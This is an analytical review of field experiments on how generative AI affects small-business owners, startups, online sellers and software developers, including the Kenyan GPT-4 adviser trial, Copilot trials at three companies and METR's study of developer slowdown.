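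The planned comparisons of men with women and of ChatGPT users with non-users found no difference either. But the trial had only about 100 women in each arm, so it could have detected only a large difference between men and women.

### Looking for the cause

To test explanations they had prepared in advance, the researchers surveyed owners about management practices, time management, use of technology and innovation. They also asked how easy or embarrassing it was to get advice, and how relevant the advice was. None of these measures changed consistently for either group. One possible reason is that the adviser helped different owners with different things. If a tenth of the owners asked about bookkeeping and another tenth about suppliers, no single measure would change much.

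The researchers had all the WhatsApp messages between the owners and the AI adviser. Owners in the AI group sent 4,810 messages and received an average of nearly 24 suggestions each. The researchers examined each step from question to decision to find where high and low performers began to differ.

Low performers did not use the adviser less than high performers. About 88% of low performers and 84% of high performers asked at least one question. Low performers sent 18.6 messages on average and high performers sent 15.5, with medians of 9 and 8.5. None of these differences was significant.

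High and low performers apparently asked about the same things. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the questions into ten topics, such as farming, finance, marketing and new business ideas, and the mix was similar for both groups. In a more sensitive test, they converted each owner's messages into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and trained a model to guess from it whether the owner was a high or low performer. The model was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than the 51.8% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

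**Did the adviser give them worse answers?** The same test on the answers gave 48.2%, again no better than guessing. This is expected, because the adviser only had the information that the owner typed.

**Owners listened to the advice, whether or not it helped them.** In follow-up surveys, owners described new products, services and processes, and the change that had mattered most. Words that appeared in the adviser's answers to an owner were 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's description of changes, after accounting for the words in the owner's own questions. This held for both high and low performers. A model also predicted from the descriptions whether an owner had the adviser, with 61.7% accuracy compared with 50.5% for guessing.

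The researchers found that low and high performers acted on different parts of the advice. Among low performers, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing their changes, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with the adviser. Among high performers, the adviser made no significant difference to these mentions.

High performers were also 10.8 percentage points more likely to mention the AI when describing their changes, though the survey didn't prompt them to. The increase for low performers was a statistically insignificant 1.8 points. High performers used 20% more uncommon words, which the researchers defined as words that five or fewer owners used, such as "detergent", "arcade" and "rabbit". An owner who writes about detergent is more likely to have done something specific to the business than one who writes about "customers" and "price".

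Some owners described what they had changed. One cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories. Another owner turned to solar after getting advice on keeping the power on during blackouts. A poultry farmer bought chicks that the adviser recommended and reported selling them for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150. Low performers with the adviser more often wrote about special offers, price cuts and posting on social media.

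The researchers conclude that both groups received suggestions of similarly mixed quality, and that high performers were better at choosing among them. A price cut pays for itself only if it brings in enough extra customers, and advertising costs money whether or not anyone responds. The Kenyan data alone can't show why judgment might matter more in open-ended work than in answering customers' emails.

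### Does the explanation hold up?

It fits the facts, but several things in the same data count against treating it as established.

High performers discount and advertise too. In the control group, 52% of them mentioned doing so, compared with 39% of low performers. The adviser raised the low performers' share to about 51%, which made them look more like successful owners in this respect. Some high performers' success stories include discounts. The poultry farmer cut some prices slightly, and another owner wrote that first-time customers' discounts had "really proved worthwhile". If discounts hurt low performers, the cause must be something else about their businesses, such as thinner margins or less cash to wait for new customers, and may have nothing to do with judgment.

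The low performers' loss is too large to come only from the extra owners who turned to discounts or advertising. The average low performer with the adviser lost roughly 2,500 shillings a month. If the whole loss fell on those extra 12 in every 100 owners, each would have lost about 21,000 shillings a month. The average owner in the whole sample, high performers included, made only about 19,600 in monthly profit before the trial. The adviser may also have led owners who would have discounted anyway to cut prices further, which the researchers' measure wouldn't pick up, or low performers may have made other bad changes.

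The measure is crude. The researchers searched the descriptions for fragments such as "free", "discount", "offer", "reduc" and "adver". One low performer in the control group wrote about having reduced debts, which the search would have counted as a discount. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that such keyword searches make errors. These errors should affect both groups about equally, so they are more likely to obscure a real difference than to create one.

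The researchers published two owners' conversations with the adviser to show how people used it, and these give some sense of what may have happened. A milk seller in the low-performing half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser offered five suggestions, and the seller typed "5" to hear more about flexible pricing. The seller later asked what else to sell, chose other dairy products from another list of five, and then reported that reliable suppliers were hard to find and customers didn't like the new products. The adviser then suggested cheese and ice cream, among other things. Six of the seller's ten messages were a single digit.

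One owner in the high-performing half, who ran a fast-food joint next to a minibus terminus, objected to the adviser's ideas. The owner said that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that most customers had low or middle incomes. Community events would also cost money, and customer feedback might be unreliable because many customers were passengers passing through. The adviser responded to each objection with cheaper or more suitable versions of its ideas.

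These two chats don't show the whole result. They come from two of 322 people, and low performers in general didn't type significantly more single digits than high performers. In the milk seller's chat, the adviser also gave its list without asking anything about the business, although its instructions told it to find out about the business first. An owner who doesn't volunteer the right details gets generic advice, but in this case the adviser was partly responsible.

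### An explanation the researchers dropped

Good and bad choices are the team's second explanation. In the first public draft, dated 21 December 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) blamed the questions, writing that low performers had asked for help with "much more challenging business tasks". A February 2024 draft gave the same explanation.

To measure how difficult each question was, they compared its embedding with those of two benchmark questions, one about a business in serious trouble and the other about a business with few problems. The closer a question was to the first, the more challenging they rated it. One question near the top of the scale came from the owner of a shop going bankrupt for lack of demand, while one near the bottom came from someone with 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding into a new location.

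High performers' questions scored 0.22 s.d. lower on this scale, but the researchers called the evidence weak (p = 0.10). It was stronger when they counted each message separately (p = 0.04). A deeper problem is that the scale may largely measure how badly a business is doing. Low performers are by definition doing worse, so they will describe more trouble whatever they ask for help with.

The later versions find no meaningful difference in what the two groups asked and attribute the gap between them to what they did with the answers. The main estimates also changed between versions.

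| Version | Low performers | High performers | Difference | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | roughly 10% worse | just over 20% better | not in the abstract | harder questions |
| February 2024 draft | about 8% worse | just over 15% better | 0.27 s.d. | harder questions |
| Later working paper | about 8% worse | just over 15% better | 0.27 s.d. | choice of advice |
| Later preprint | nearly 10% worse | perhaps over 15% better | nearly 0.25 s.d. | choice of advice |
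| *Management Science* | nearly 10% worse | perhaps over 15% better | over 0.20 s.d. | choice of advice |

The basic finding held through every revision, and modest changes to the estimates are normal. The change in explanation matters more, because text analyses of the same conversations supported two different explanations within about a year. The researchers planned neither analysis in advance and describe the second as exploratory, so the current explanation is tentative.

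In April 2026 the economics index EconPapers still showed the study's December 2023 abstract, with its 20% gain and its claim about harder questions. Popular accounts of the newer version tend to leave out its caveats. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* summarizes it under the heading "Judgment Decides Value", but the trial measured past revenue and profit, not judgment, and these also depend on location, capital, competition and luck.

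### Who the result applies to

Owners reported all the money figures themselves. The researchers used standard survey questions, including the direct question about profit that earlier work found most accurate, and averaged several answers to reduce noise. The adviser could still have changed what owners reported without changing what they earned. Grateful owners might exaggerate their earnings, but that would raise the figures for everyone, and low performers reported less. Better record-keeping could have lowered the reported figures, which would fit the pattern better, but the surveys covered record-keeping as part of management practices, and those didn't change in any consistent way.

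Splitting owners at the median is simple and hard to manipulate, and the split uses three surveys, so one unlucky week doesn't determine who counts as a low performer. But it groups owners just below the median with the poorest owners, even though owners just below the median have much more in common with owners just above it. The split therefore can't show at what level of performance the adviser starts to help rather than harm, or whether the poorest owners bear most of the loss.

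The high performers probably did not gain by taking customers from the low performers in the study. The owners lived all over Kenya, with about a fifth in Nairobi, and the control group could not use the adviser because it only answered phone numbers on a list. The owners' gains may still have come partly at the expense of neighbouring shops outside the study, and their losses may have partly benefited those shops. If every fast-food joint at a terminus got the same tips about loyalty cards, each would probably gain less from them.

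The business owners in the sample were young, educated and online. More than half had finished college, and all had completed three surveys before the intervention began. Otis and colleagues argue that Facebook is so widely used in Kenya that recruiting there is more representative than it would be elsewhere, though they accept that the owners may be more digitally literate than most. The trial can't show whether an older market trader with little schooling would use such an adviser less, and so miss its benefits and avoid its harm, or would trust it more.

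The researchers' own accounts also disagree about how new AI was to these owners. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool. The appendix to the published paper reports that 36% were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. Both can't be true, and the appendix is the better source because it tabulates the survey answers. If it is right, about a third of the control group already had a chatbot they could ask for business advice. The trial would then have measured what a tailored adviser adds for a group that already had some access to AI, and it could understate the effect of AI on owners with none.

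The two-month follow-up was longer than in most AI experiments at the time, but it is short for a business. Discounts and advertising cost money immediately and may win loyal customers later, so some of the early losses could reverse. Low performers might also learn which suggestions to ignore, or stop using the adviser. High performers' new products could turn out to be fads. The researchers mention possible longer-term effects but didn't measure them.

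The adviser would be easy to improve in several ways. It used GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and newer models are far more capable. The owners in the published conversations kept reintroducing their businesses, and the adviser had no information about their accounts, stock or competitors. The researchers suggest giving the model more of this information, training owners for longer than five minutes, refining the instructions and warning owners about tactics that destroy margins. A better model would probably give better advice, but that advice might also be more persuasive, and an owner with little cash could still lose money by following a plan that sounds sensible.

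Holtz told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help the overwhelming majority of people. The researchers did not test those tweaks in this trial, where everyone in the AI group got the same adviser. Holtz also mentioned some evidence that human coaches can help owners use AI advice, and other trials with entrepreneurs have begun to examine this.

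Testing such an adviser on struggling owners again raises an ethical question, because some participants in the first trial ended up poorer. Otis and colleagues defend their experiment on the grounds that nobody knew in advance which group would do better, that participants had consented, and that owners could stop using the adviser at any time. They add that learning about the harm from a few hundred owners is better than giving the tool to millions and never finding out. The first argument is weaker for anyone who now wants to give struggling owners a similar adviser without changing it.

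## Do other founders and small firms gain in the same uneven way?

Other founders and small firms also gain unevenly from AI, but experiments with them haven't repeated the Kenyan pattern, in which struggling owners lost money. The most informative experiment involved 515 startups in autumn 2025, and Rembrand Koning worked on both it and the Kenyan trial. Startups that learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI earned nearly twice as much revenue as those that didn't. A small minority of startups gained the most, but they don't seem to have been mainly the ones that were ahead when the trial began.

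### Same tools, different lessons

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) examines why AI can speed up many tasks without improving a firm's results much. One reason is that any one task is only a small share of the work. Coding, for example, fills about 15% of a developer's day. Another reason, which Kim and colleagues call the mapping problem, is that managers tend to try AI on the most obvious tasks, such as drafting emails, and may never find the parts of the business where it would be most valuable.

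The trial took place inside the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator (a short programme that helps young firms grow and meet investors) at the business school INSEAD. The startups came from the Americas, Europe, Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, and the median team had four people. At the start, 55.3% of the startups had customers and about a third had revenue, according to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

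Every startup received credits and software worth about $25,000 from companies such as Google Cloud and OpenAI, plus a three-hour technical class each week. The researchers varied only a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied standard topics, such as how to define an ideal customer and test a business idea. The other 255 looked at firms that had rebuilt their work around AI, with diagrams of each process before and after.

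*Redesigning Workflows for AI* (Nielsen, 2026) describes several of these firms. FazeShift handles the payments that companies are owed. This process usually has eight steps, and clerks copy data by hand between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI run the whole process and left people to deal with the exceptions. Ryz Labs gave the same product description to several AI coding tools, showed the best version to a user, rebuilt it during the call and tested it again. Ranger started by selling software testing as a manual service. Its founder learned which steps were routine, automated them, and put off raising money from investors.

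Both groups had AI, so the trial measures what founders gain from knowing where to use it, not what AI itself adds to a business. Even the control group's startups averaged 6.1 uses of AI by the end.

### What the workshops changed

| Outcome | Startups that studied the AI cases, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
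| Chance of winning paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital they said they needed | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for workers | No change |

The extra uses were mostly in product development, strategy and business operations, while both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The extra tasks were internal ones, such as writing code or building financial models, but the groups did about the same amount of outreach to customers and investors.

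*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that used AI to classify work, check compliance and price bids. The startup hired no technical staff, and its revenue rose from zero to $40,000, from four customers, during the ten-week programme.

Founders reported their uses and tasks in weekly surveys. Two people independently checked each reported use of AI and removed repeats, and a third settled disagreements. But the founders in the treated group had spent an hour a week learning to recognise uses of AI, so they may have reported uses that founders in the control group also had but didn't think to mention. The 44% figure could be somewhat too high as a result. This difference in reporting seems less likely to explain the near doubling of reported revenue.

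The revenue gains were largest above the 90th percentile, but each group of about 255 startups has only about 25 firms in that range. A few very good or very bad quarters among those firms could move the average a lot.

thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a set of reading notes written with help from chatbots, points to a chart in which 46.6% of treated startups and 48.1% of the control group had any revenue. If those are figures from the end of the programme, the workshops raised revenue by helping some startups earn much more, and didn't help more startups earn something. That fits the large gains at the top, but it is hard to square with the 11-point rise in the share with paying customers.

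*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the registered plan by Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months later. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The paper is dated 30 March 2026, less than six months after the workshops were due to end on 17 October 2025, so it was too early to measure six-month survival.

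The fall in demand for capital is based on how much money founders said they needed. The percentage and the dollar figure together imply that the control group wanted about $560,000 on average. Startups that can do more with a small team may well need less money. But the treated founders had also just studied Ranger, whose founder delayed fundraising, and some may have been repeating that lesson.

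Buteau also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This mostly restates the earlier revenue multiple of about 1.9, since the treated startups found 2.7 more uses each and 26% compounded 2.7 times gives the same figure. The estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only through the number of uses. If they also changed what startups sold or how they charged for it, 26% is too high.

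No outcome measured the quality of the work. thinkingaides highlights one startup that replaced a part-time designer with AI and another that had an AI agent write plans for clinical trials. Those savings could turn into costs if nobody catches the mistakes, and ten weeks is a short time for such mistakes to show up.

### Were the winners ahead at the start?

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, but this doesn't show that the startups that were strongest at the outset gained most. The percentiles rank startups by revenue at the end of the trial, and the researchers compared the 90th percentile of the treated group with that of the control group. A startup near the top at the end could have started anywhere in the ranking.

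Suppose each group has ten startups, and the best one in the control group finishes with $30,000 in revenue. In the treated group, the startup that led at the beginning finishes with $20,000, while one that began with no revenue finishes with $60,000. The highest revenue in the treated group is then twice the highest in the control group, but it comes from the startup that began with none, not from the early leader.

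Kim and colleagues could also compare startups by baseline performance, as the Kenyan team did with shop owners, because they had given each startup a traction score before the trial. The score ran from 0 to 3, with one point each for having revenue, having raised investment and having launched a product. They also used it to balance the groups when assigning startups.

They found no larger gains among startups with more traction. The one clear difference was that the effect on winning customers was 19.6 percentage points larger for startups that didn't have any yet. Since 55.3% had customers at the start and the overall effect was 11 points, this implies a gain of roughly 22 points for startups without customers and 2 points for the rest. Some of that difference is automatic, since a startup that already has customers can't win its first one.

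Kim and colleagues argue that if the obstacle were general business skill, the stronger startups should have gained more from the workshops, and that since they didn't, the obstacle was probably that founders didn't know where to look. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. Comparing the effects in two halves of a sample gives a margin of error about twice as wide as measuring the effect in the whole sample, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the stronger startups. The traction score reflects a startup's age as well as its founders' ability, because older startups have had more time to launch something.

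Founders with technical backgrounds didn't gain more either, although *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will do more for a venture's performance when its founders have technical expertise. The paper also predicts that AI will do more for a venture's viability when founders lack managerial expertise, because AI can supply some of the broad knowledge that managers have. The startup trial isn't a very good test of the first prediction, because everyone in it took three hours of technical classes a week, which may have removed much of the programmers' advantage.

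The trial doesn't contradict the Kenyan result. Its weakest participants were founders who had joined an AI accelerator, and they had far more help than the five-minute introduction Kenyan owners got. A milk seller losing customers isn't much like a four-person startup that hasn't launched, even though each would count as a low performer in its own trial.

### Training for ordinary small firms

The firms in the Czech programme that raised AI adoption by 26% are closer to ordinary small businesses. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that these firms also made new business connections and grew more, but gives no figures for either.

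The programme is probably AI Klub. Pereira-Lopez et al. (2025) registered the trial in *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* with colleagues from the World Bank and other institutions. Owners attended group workshops between October 2024 and February 2025 and practised using tools such as ChatGPT and the design program Canva Pro for marketing, sales, product development and finance. Of 307 firms that expressed interest, 168 entered the trial. The researchers invited two groups of 56 to the workshops and gave the remaining 56 nothing during the study.

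With 112 firms in one group and 56 in the other, the trial can reliably detect only large gains in sales, of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, although data on each firm's earlier sales would lower that threshold somewhat. The researchers registered the trial in April 2025, two months after the workshops were due to end, and the public entry describes the outcomes only in general terms. The registration therefore gives less protection against chance findings than the Kenyan plan did.

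The growth result is also hard to attribute to AI. Owners who meet other owners in person over several sessions may find suppliers and customers there, and the control group had no equivalent meetings. This hardly matters to a government deciding whether to pay for such a programme, because it would be paying for the meetings too.

Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan study, suggested that human coaches might help owners make better use of AI advice. Neither the Czech trial nor the startup trial tests this for struggling businesses. The World Bank's account of the Czech programme doesn't separate weaker firms from stronger ones. In the startup trial, firms with little traction gained at least as much from the workshops as other firms, which is mildly encouraging. But both arms of the trial had the same technical classes and mentors, so it can't show whether that help protected anyone from bad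 advice.

A direct test would give struggling owners the same AI adviser, with and without a coach, and follow their profits. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Adoption in SMEs* describes a partial version of this test. Small firms that want to improve their use of AI attend a half-day workshop, and the researchers test whether further support, such as access to AI tools or help putting them into use, leads the firms to adopt AI. If help with implementation matters much more than access, cheap chatbots alone will probably do little for firms like these.

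The World Bank suggests that the less profitable Kenyan owners failed to gain because they "struggled to use AI tools effectively". But they sent the adviser as many messages as the successful owners did, and training in how to use a chatbot might not have helped them judge which of the adviser's suggestions to follow.

### When a retail platform supplies the AI

Owners don't have to judge any advice if someone else runs the AI for them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven field experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, where hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers sell to buyers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business. In most of the experiments it randomly chose which customers got the AI version, and in one it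 randomly chose products.

The size of the gain depended on what the AI replaced. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3% compared with a control group that had no live help at that stage. AI that interpreted search queries raised sales by 2% to 3% compared with a search engine that already worked fairly well. AI-written product descriptions had a similar effect. In advertising, Fang and colleagues found effects too small to detect.

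They had less detailed data for the other two experiments. AI improved sellers' success rate in contesting chargebacks, which are payments that a customer's bank takes back after a dispute, by 15%. Live translation of chats raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

The extra sales came from more people buying something, while the average basket stayed about the same size. Customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings, so the AI probably didn't lead many people to buy things they regretted. Fang and colleagues estimate the total gain at about $5 in sales per customer per year, but the experiments don't show how much of that became profit for the sellers.

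The gains were clearly uneven among buyers. New, less active and lower-spending customers increased their purchases the most, probably because experienced shoppers already knew how to find what they wanted. Among sellers, the estimates often pointed to larger gains for smaller and newer shops, but they were too imprecise to rule out equal gains. If the pattern is real, it is the opposite of the one in Kenya. A likely reason is that the platform made all the decisions, so a small seller could have listings that read well in 20 languages without having to choose between a discount and a new product line.

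The experiments took place within a single company, with short follow-ups and the models of 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others were consultants to it, but randomly comparing spending across very large numbers of customers left little room for bias. The experiments can't show whether the extra spending was new or came from other websites. If rival platforms add the same features, some of the gain will probably disappear.

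### Who starts new businesses

Trials with existing firms leave out people who start a business because AI has made it cheaper. Two American studies look for this effect by comparing industries or places before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI encourages people to start businesses, the number of new firms should rise more where more of the work is exposed to AI.

Two studies find that startup formation rose more where exposure to generative AI was higher. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) estimates that it rose 20% more in highly exposed industries than in less exposed ones, with a gap that appeared in the first quarter of 2023 and kept growing. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds a 6% rise in the number of startups in more exposed markets, where a market is one industry in one state. The second study mainly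 counts the kind of high-growth firm that venture capitalists invest in, so the two estimates unsurprisingly differ.

The 20% estimate may be partly circular. Bena and colleagues measure exposure by what people were asking Claude to do in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. If an industry had many new startups by then, their founders were probably using Claude, and the industry would look highly exposed partly because it had so many startups. The resulting ranking of industries has correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 with rankings from two other measures, so the circularity probably explains only part of the result.

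Bena and colleagues find that more new firms also started in regions with little venture capital and few specialised workers. Gupta and colleagues find that venture capitalists who had invested more in exposed markets made 7% more investments, but the average first investment was 12% smaller. Both findings fit the idea that startups now need less money to get going.

The founders are a narrower group. In exposed industries, they have increasingly come from occupations that use AI heavily, and they describe themselves more by their technical and AI skills than by their ability to raise money or make deals. Most had worked at companies that were hiring, and they don't appear to have taken pay cuts to start their firms, which suggests that most started them because they saw an opportunity and few because they had lost a job. However, Bena and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for the founders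 of only about a third of the startups, and people with technical careers may be more likely to have a profile.

A programmer in a small city may now find it easier to start a company without moving to San Francisco, but there is less evidence of new opportunities for people who have never done this kind of work.

Workers in existing startups did less well. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021 and found that a startup fully exposed to AI cut its staff by 8% after ChatGPT's release. The average startup was 31% exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. Junior employees bore most of the job losses, and about half of those who left took around six months longer to find another job. Meanwhile, exposed startups became more likely to reach the top quarter for sales.

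Startups whose founders had coding experience or computer science degrees made the largest staff cuts. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that technical founders are best placed to take advantage of AI. The cuts suggest that technical founders change their firms the most when other founders get no training, though cutting staff isn't the same as making more money.

*AI-Native Firms*, a working paper on American startups, finds that those built around AI have 25% fewer employees than others of the same age and industry. Engineers make up a larger share of their staff, and managers and entry-level workers a smaller share. Their valuations are similar, so they are worth about a third more per employee. That gain goes to founders and investors, and to employees only if they own shares.

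The two studies of new firms report different effects on jobs because they cover different firms. Bena and colleagues find 7% more employment and 5% higher average earnings in new firms in exposed industries, but this result covers only the youngest firms. Gupta and colleagues find almost no net change in startup employment, because the jobs that new startups create roughly offset those that existing startups cut. The mix of jobs still shifts towards senior staff.

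Evidence from China suggests that new firms clustered where there was already AI expertise. Bena and colleagues cite research by Cai and others, who divided the country into squares of about five square kilometres. After ChatGPT's release, registrations of small firms rose in squares where someone had held an AI patent before 2020. The American firms spread away from centres of finance, but both patterns could occur in the same country. If AI makes money less of an obstacle to starting a firm, knowing how to use AI may matter more.

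## Which software developers gain most when AI tools are tested in experiments?

Developers who are newer to their job seem to gain most from AI coding assistants, but the difference is less certain than summaries of the research suggest. Experienced developers working on code they know well seem to gain less, and in a trial in early 2025 they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Coding agents probably help experienced developers more, but it is hard to measure how much more, partly because many developers no longer want to do half their work without AI.

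### The first experiments

An experiment that Peng and colleagues published in 2023 set early expectations. They asked freelance developers recruited through the online marketplace Upwork to write the same basic web server in JavaScript. Developers with GitHub Copilot finished in 56% less time than those without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the experiment showed that Copilot saved time on this task but did not estimate the saving precisely. Less experienced developers gained more, according to Lobentanzer.

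A basic web server is also a nearly ideal task for a language model. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, argue that the model had probably learned from many similar programs. The developers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, which is rare in ordinary work.

Another early study, by Gambacorta and colleagues, looked at developers doing their real jobs at the Chinese firm Ant Group instead of a set task. It counted the lines of code they wrote when they had CodeFuse, the company's own assistant, though lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. Becker and colleagues describe the study as a randomised trial, but Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, class it as non-randomised.

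### Copilot at three companies

The largest randomised evidence comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analyses three field experiments that companies ran to decide whether to buy or expand Copilot. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot could only assist developers, not take on whole tasks.

At Microsoft, about half the developers got an email inviting them to sign up, while the control group got no invitation. Accenture, a consulting firm, ran its trial in Southeast Asia and added a training session and encouragement from managers. A large electronics manufacturer, which Cui and colleagues don't name, gave all its developers access but randomised the start date, so some teams started six weeks before others.

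| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial (control group) | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 13 | 19 | 43 |

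Among the 4,867 developers who remained after exclusions, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, is 10.3 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, so the true gain could be small or very large.

Cui and colleagues weighted each company's estimate by its precision, or one divided by the square of its standard error. This gives Microsoft about 64% of the weight in the average, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer only 6%, even though the manufacturer had the most developers. The manufacturer's estimate was imprecise because its early and late teams differed in access for only a few weeks. The 26% average therefore mostly reflects Microsoft's result, where it amounts to roughly one extra pull request per developer every month.

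The estimates are noisy partly because developers' output is irregular. At Microsoft, developers completed a pull request in only 37% of the weeks that the researchers observed. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that each experiment is noisy and that results vary between them. Accenture abandoned another trial when it laid off 42% of the participants. Including that trial, which requires some guesswork about who used Copilot, lowers the average gain to 21%.

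At all three companies, around 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, even though it was free and worked inside software they already used. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5% within two weeks. Soon afterwards, Microsoft also gave the control group access, because those developers had heard about AI coding tools and wanted to use them.

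As in the Alibaba trial, offering the tool had a much smaller effect than using it. Across Microsoft and Accenture, developers offered Copilot made about 4.7% more pull requests before the control groups got access, a difference that chance could easily explain. A manager who offered Copilot today would probably see a larger gain, because far more developers now use such tools.

At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of code changes, which suggests that quality didn't fall. At Accenture, developers who used Copilot compiled their code far more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked.

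### How much more did newer developers gain?

Only Microsoft's data include developers' tenure and seniority, so the finding about experience comes from one company. Cui and colleagues split the developers in half separately by time at Microsoft, job level and the number of pull requests they had completed before the trial.

| Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | Newer, more junior or less productive half | The rest | p-value for the difference |
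|---|---|---|---|
| Split by time at the company | +39% | +13% | 0.21 |
| Split by job level | +40% | +7% | 0.13 |
| Split by earlier output | +33% | +24% | 0.65 |

The newer half of developers gained three times as much as the rest, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The estimates for commits and builds point the same way, which makes a real difference more plausible, though these measures tend to rise and fall together.

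The evidence is stronger for the effect of being offered Copilot. In the first 29 weeks, developers with shorter tenure who were invited to use it completed 15% more pull requests than similar developers who weren't, while the estimate for longer-serving developers was a 5% decrease. The difference between the two groups is highly significant, but it may reflect both faster adoption by newer developers and a larger benefit from using the tool. By the end of the data, 81.6% of newer developers had adopted Copilot, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving ones.

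"Less experienced" here means having spent less time at Microsoft than the median developer, whose tenure was between two and four years. The newer half could therefore include someone with 15 years in the industry who had just changed jobs. The gap is smallest when developers are split by earlier output, the split closest to the one in the Kenyan trial of business owners. The results fit better with Copilot helping people who don't yet know a company's code than with it helping weak programmers.

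Cui and colleagues registered their study only after the trials had ended, so they hadn't publicly committed to these comparisons in advance, as the Kenyan team had.

### When AI made developers slower

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 highly experienced developers. These developers maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to, and earlier experiments had mostly missed such people. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

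Instead of giving AI to some people and withholding it from others, METR randomised the tasks:

1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
2. The developer forecast how long each one would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for that task.
4. The developer did the work while recording the screen, submitted it for review, made any changes the reviewer asked for and reported the total time.

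This design compares each developer's AI tasks with their other tasks, so differences in skill between developers matter much less. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, averaging two hours each. When METR allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour.

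Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this using forecasts the developers had made beforehand.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and many said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

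Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects. They call this analysis speculative because 16 developers are too few to test so many explanations. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but inexperience with it seems an unlikely cause, because those who had used it were slowed by a similar amount and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

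### Why the trials can both be right

METR chose developers who knew their code exceptionally well, so an assistant had little to add. The Microsoft estimates also show the smallest gains among people who had been at the company longest. Someone who has just joined a project can save an hour by asking an AI how a part of the code works, which the person who wrote that part doesn't need to do.

The trials also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted finished pull requests, while METR timed tasks of a fixed scope. These measures can give different results. In METR's trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. They also took 19% longer to finish tasks, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. Measuring lines of code would therefore have shown a gain in the same trial. The extra lines may have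 included useful tests or features, but they could also have been padding.

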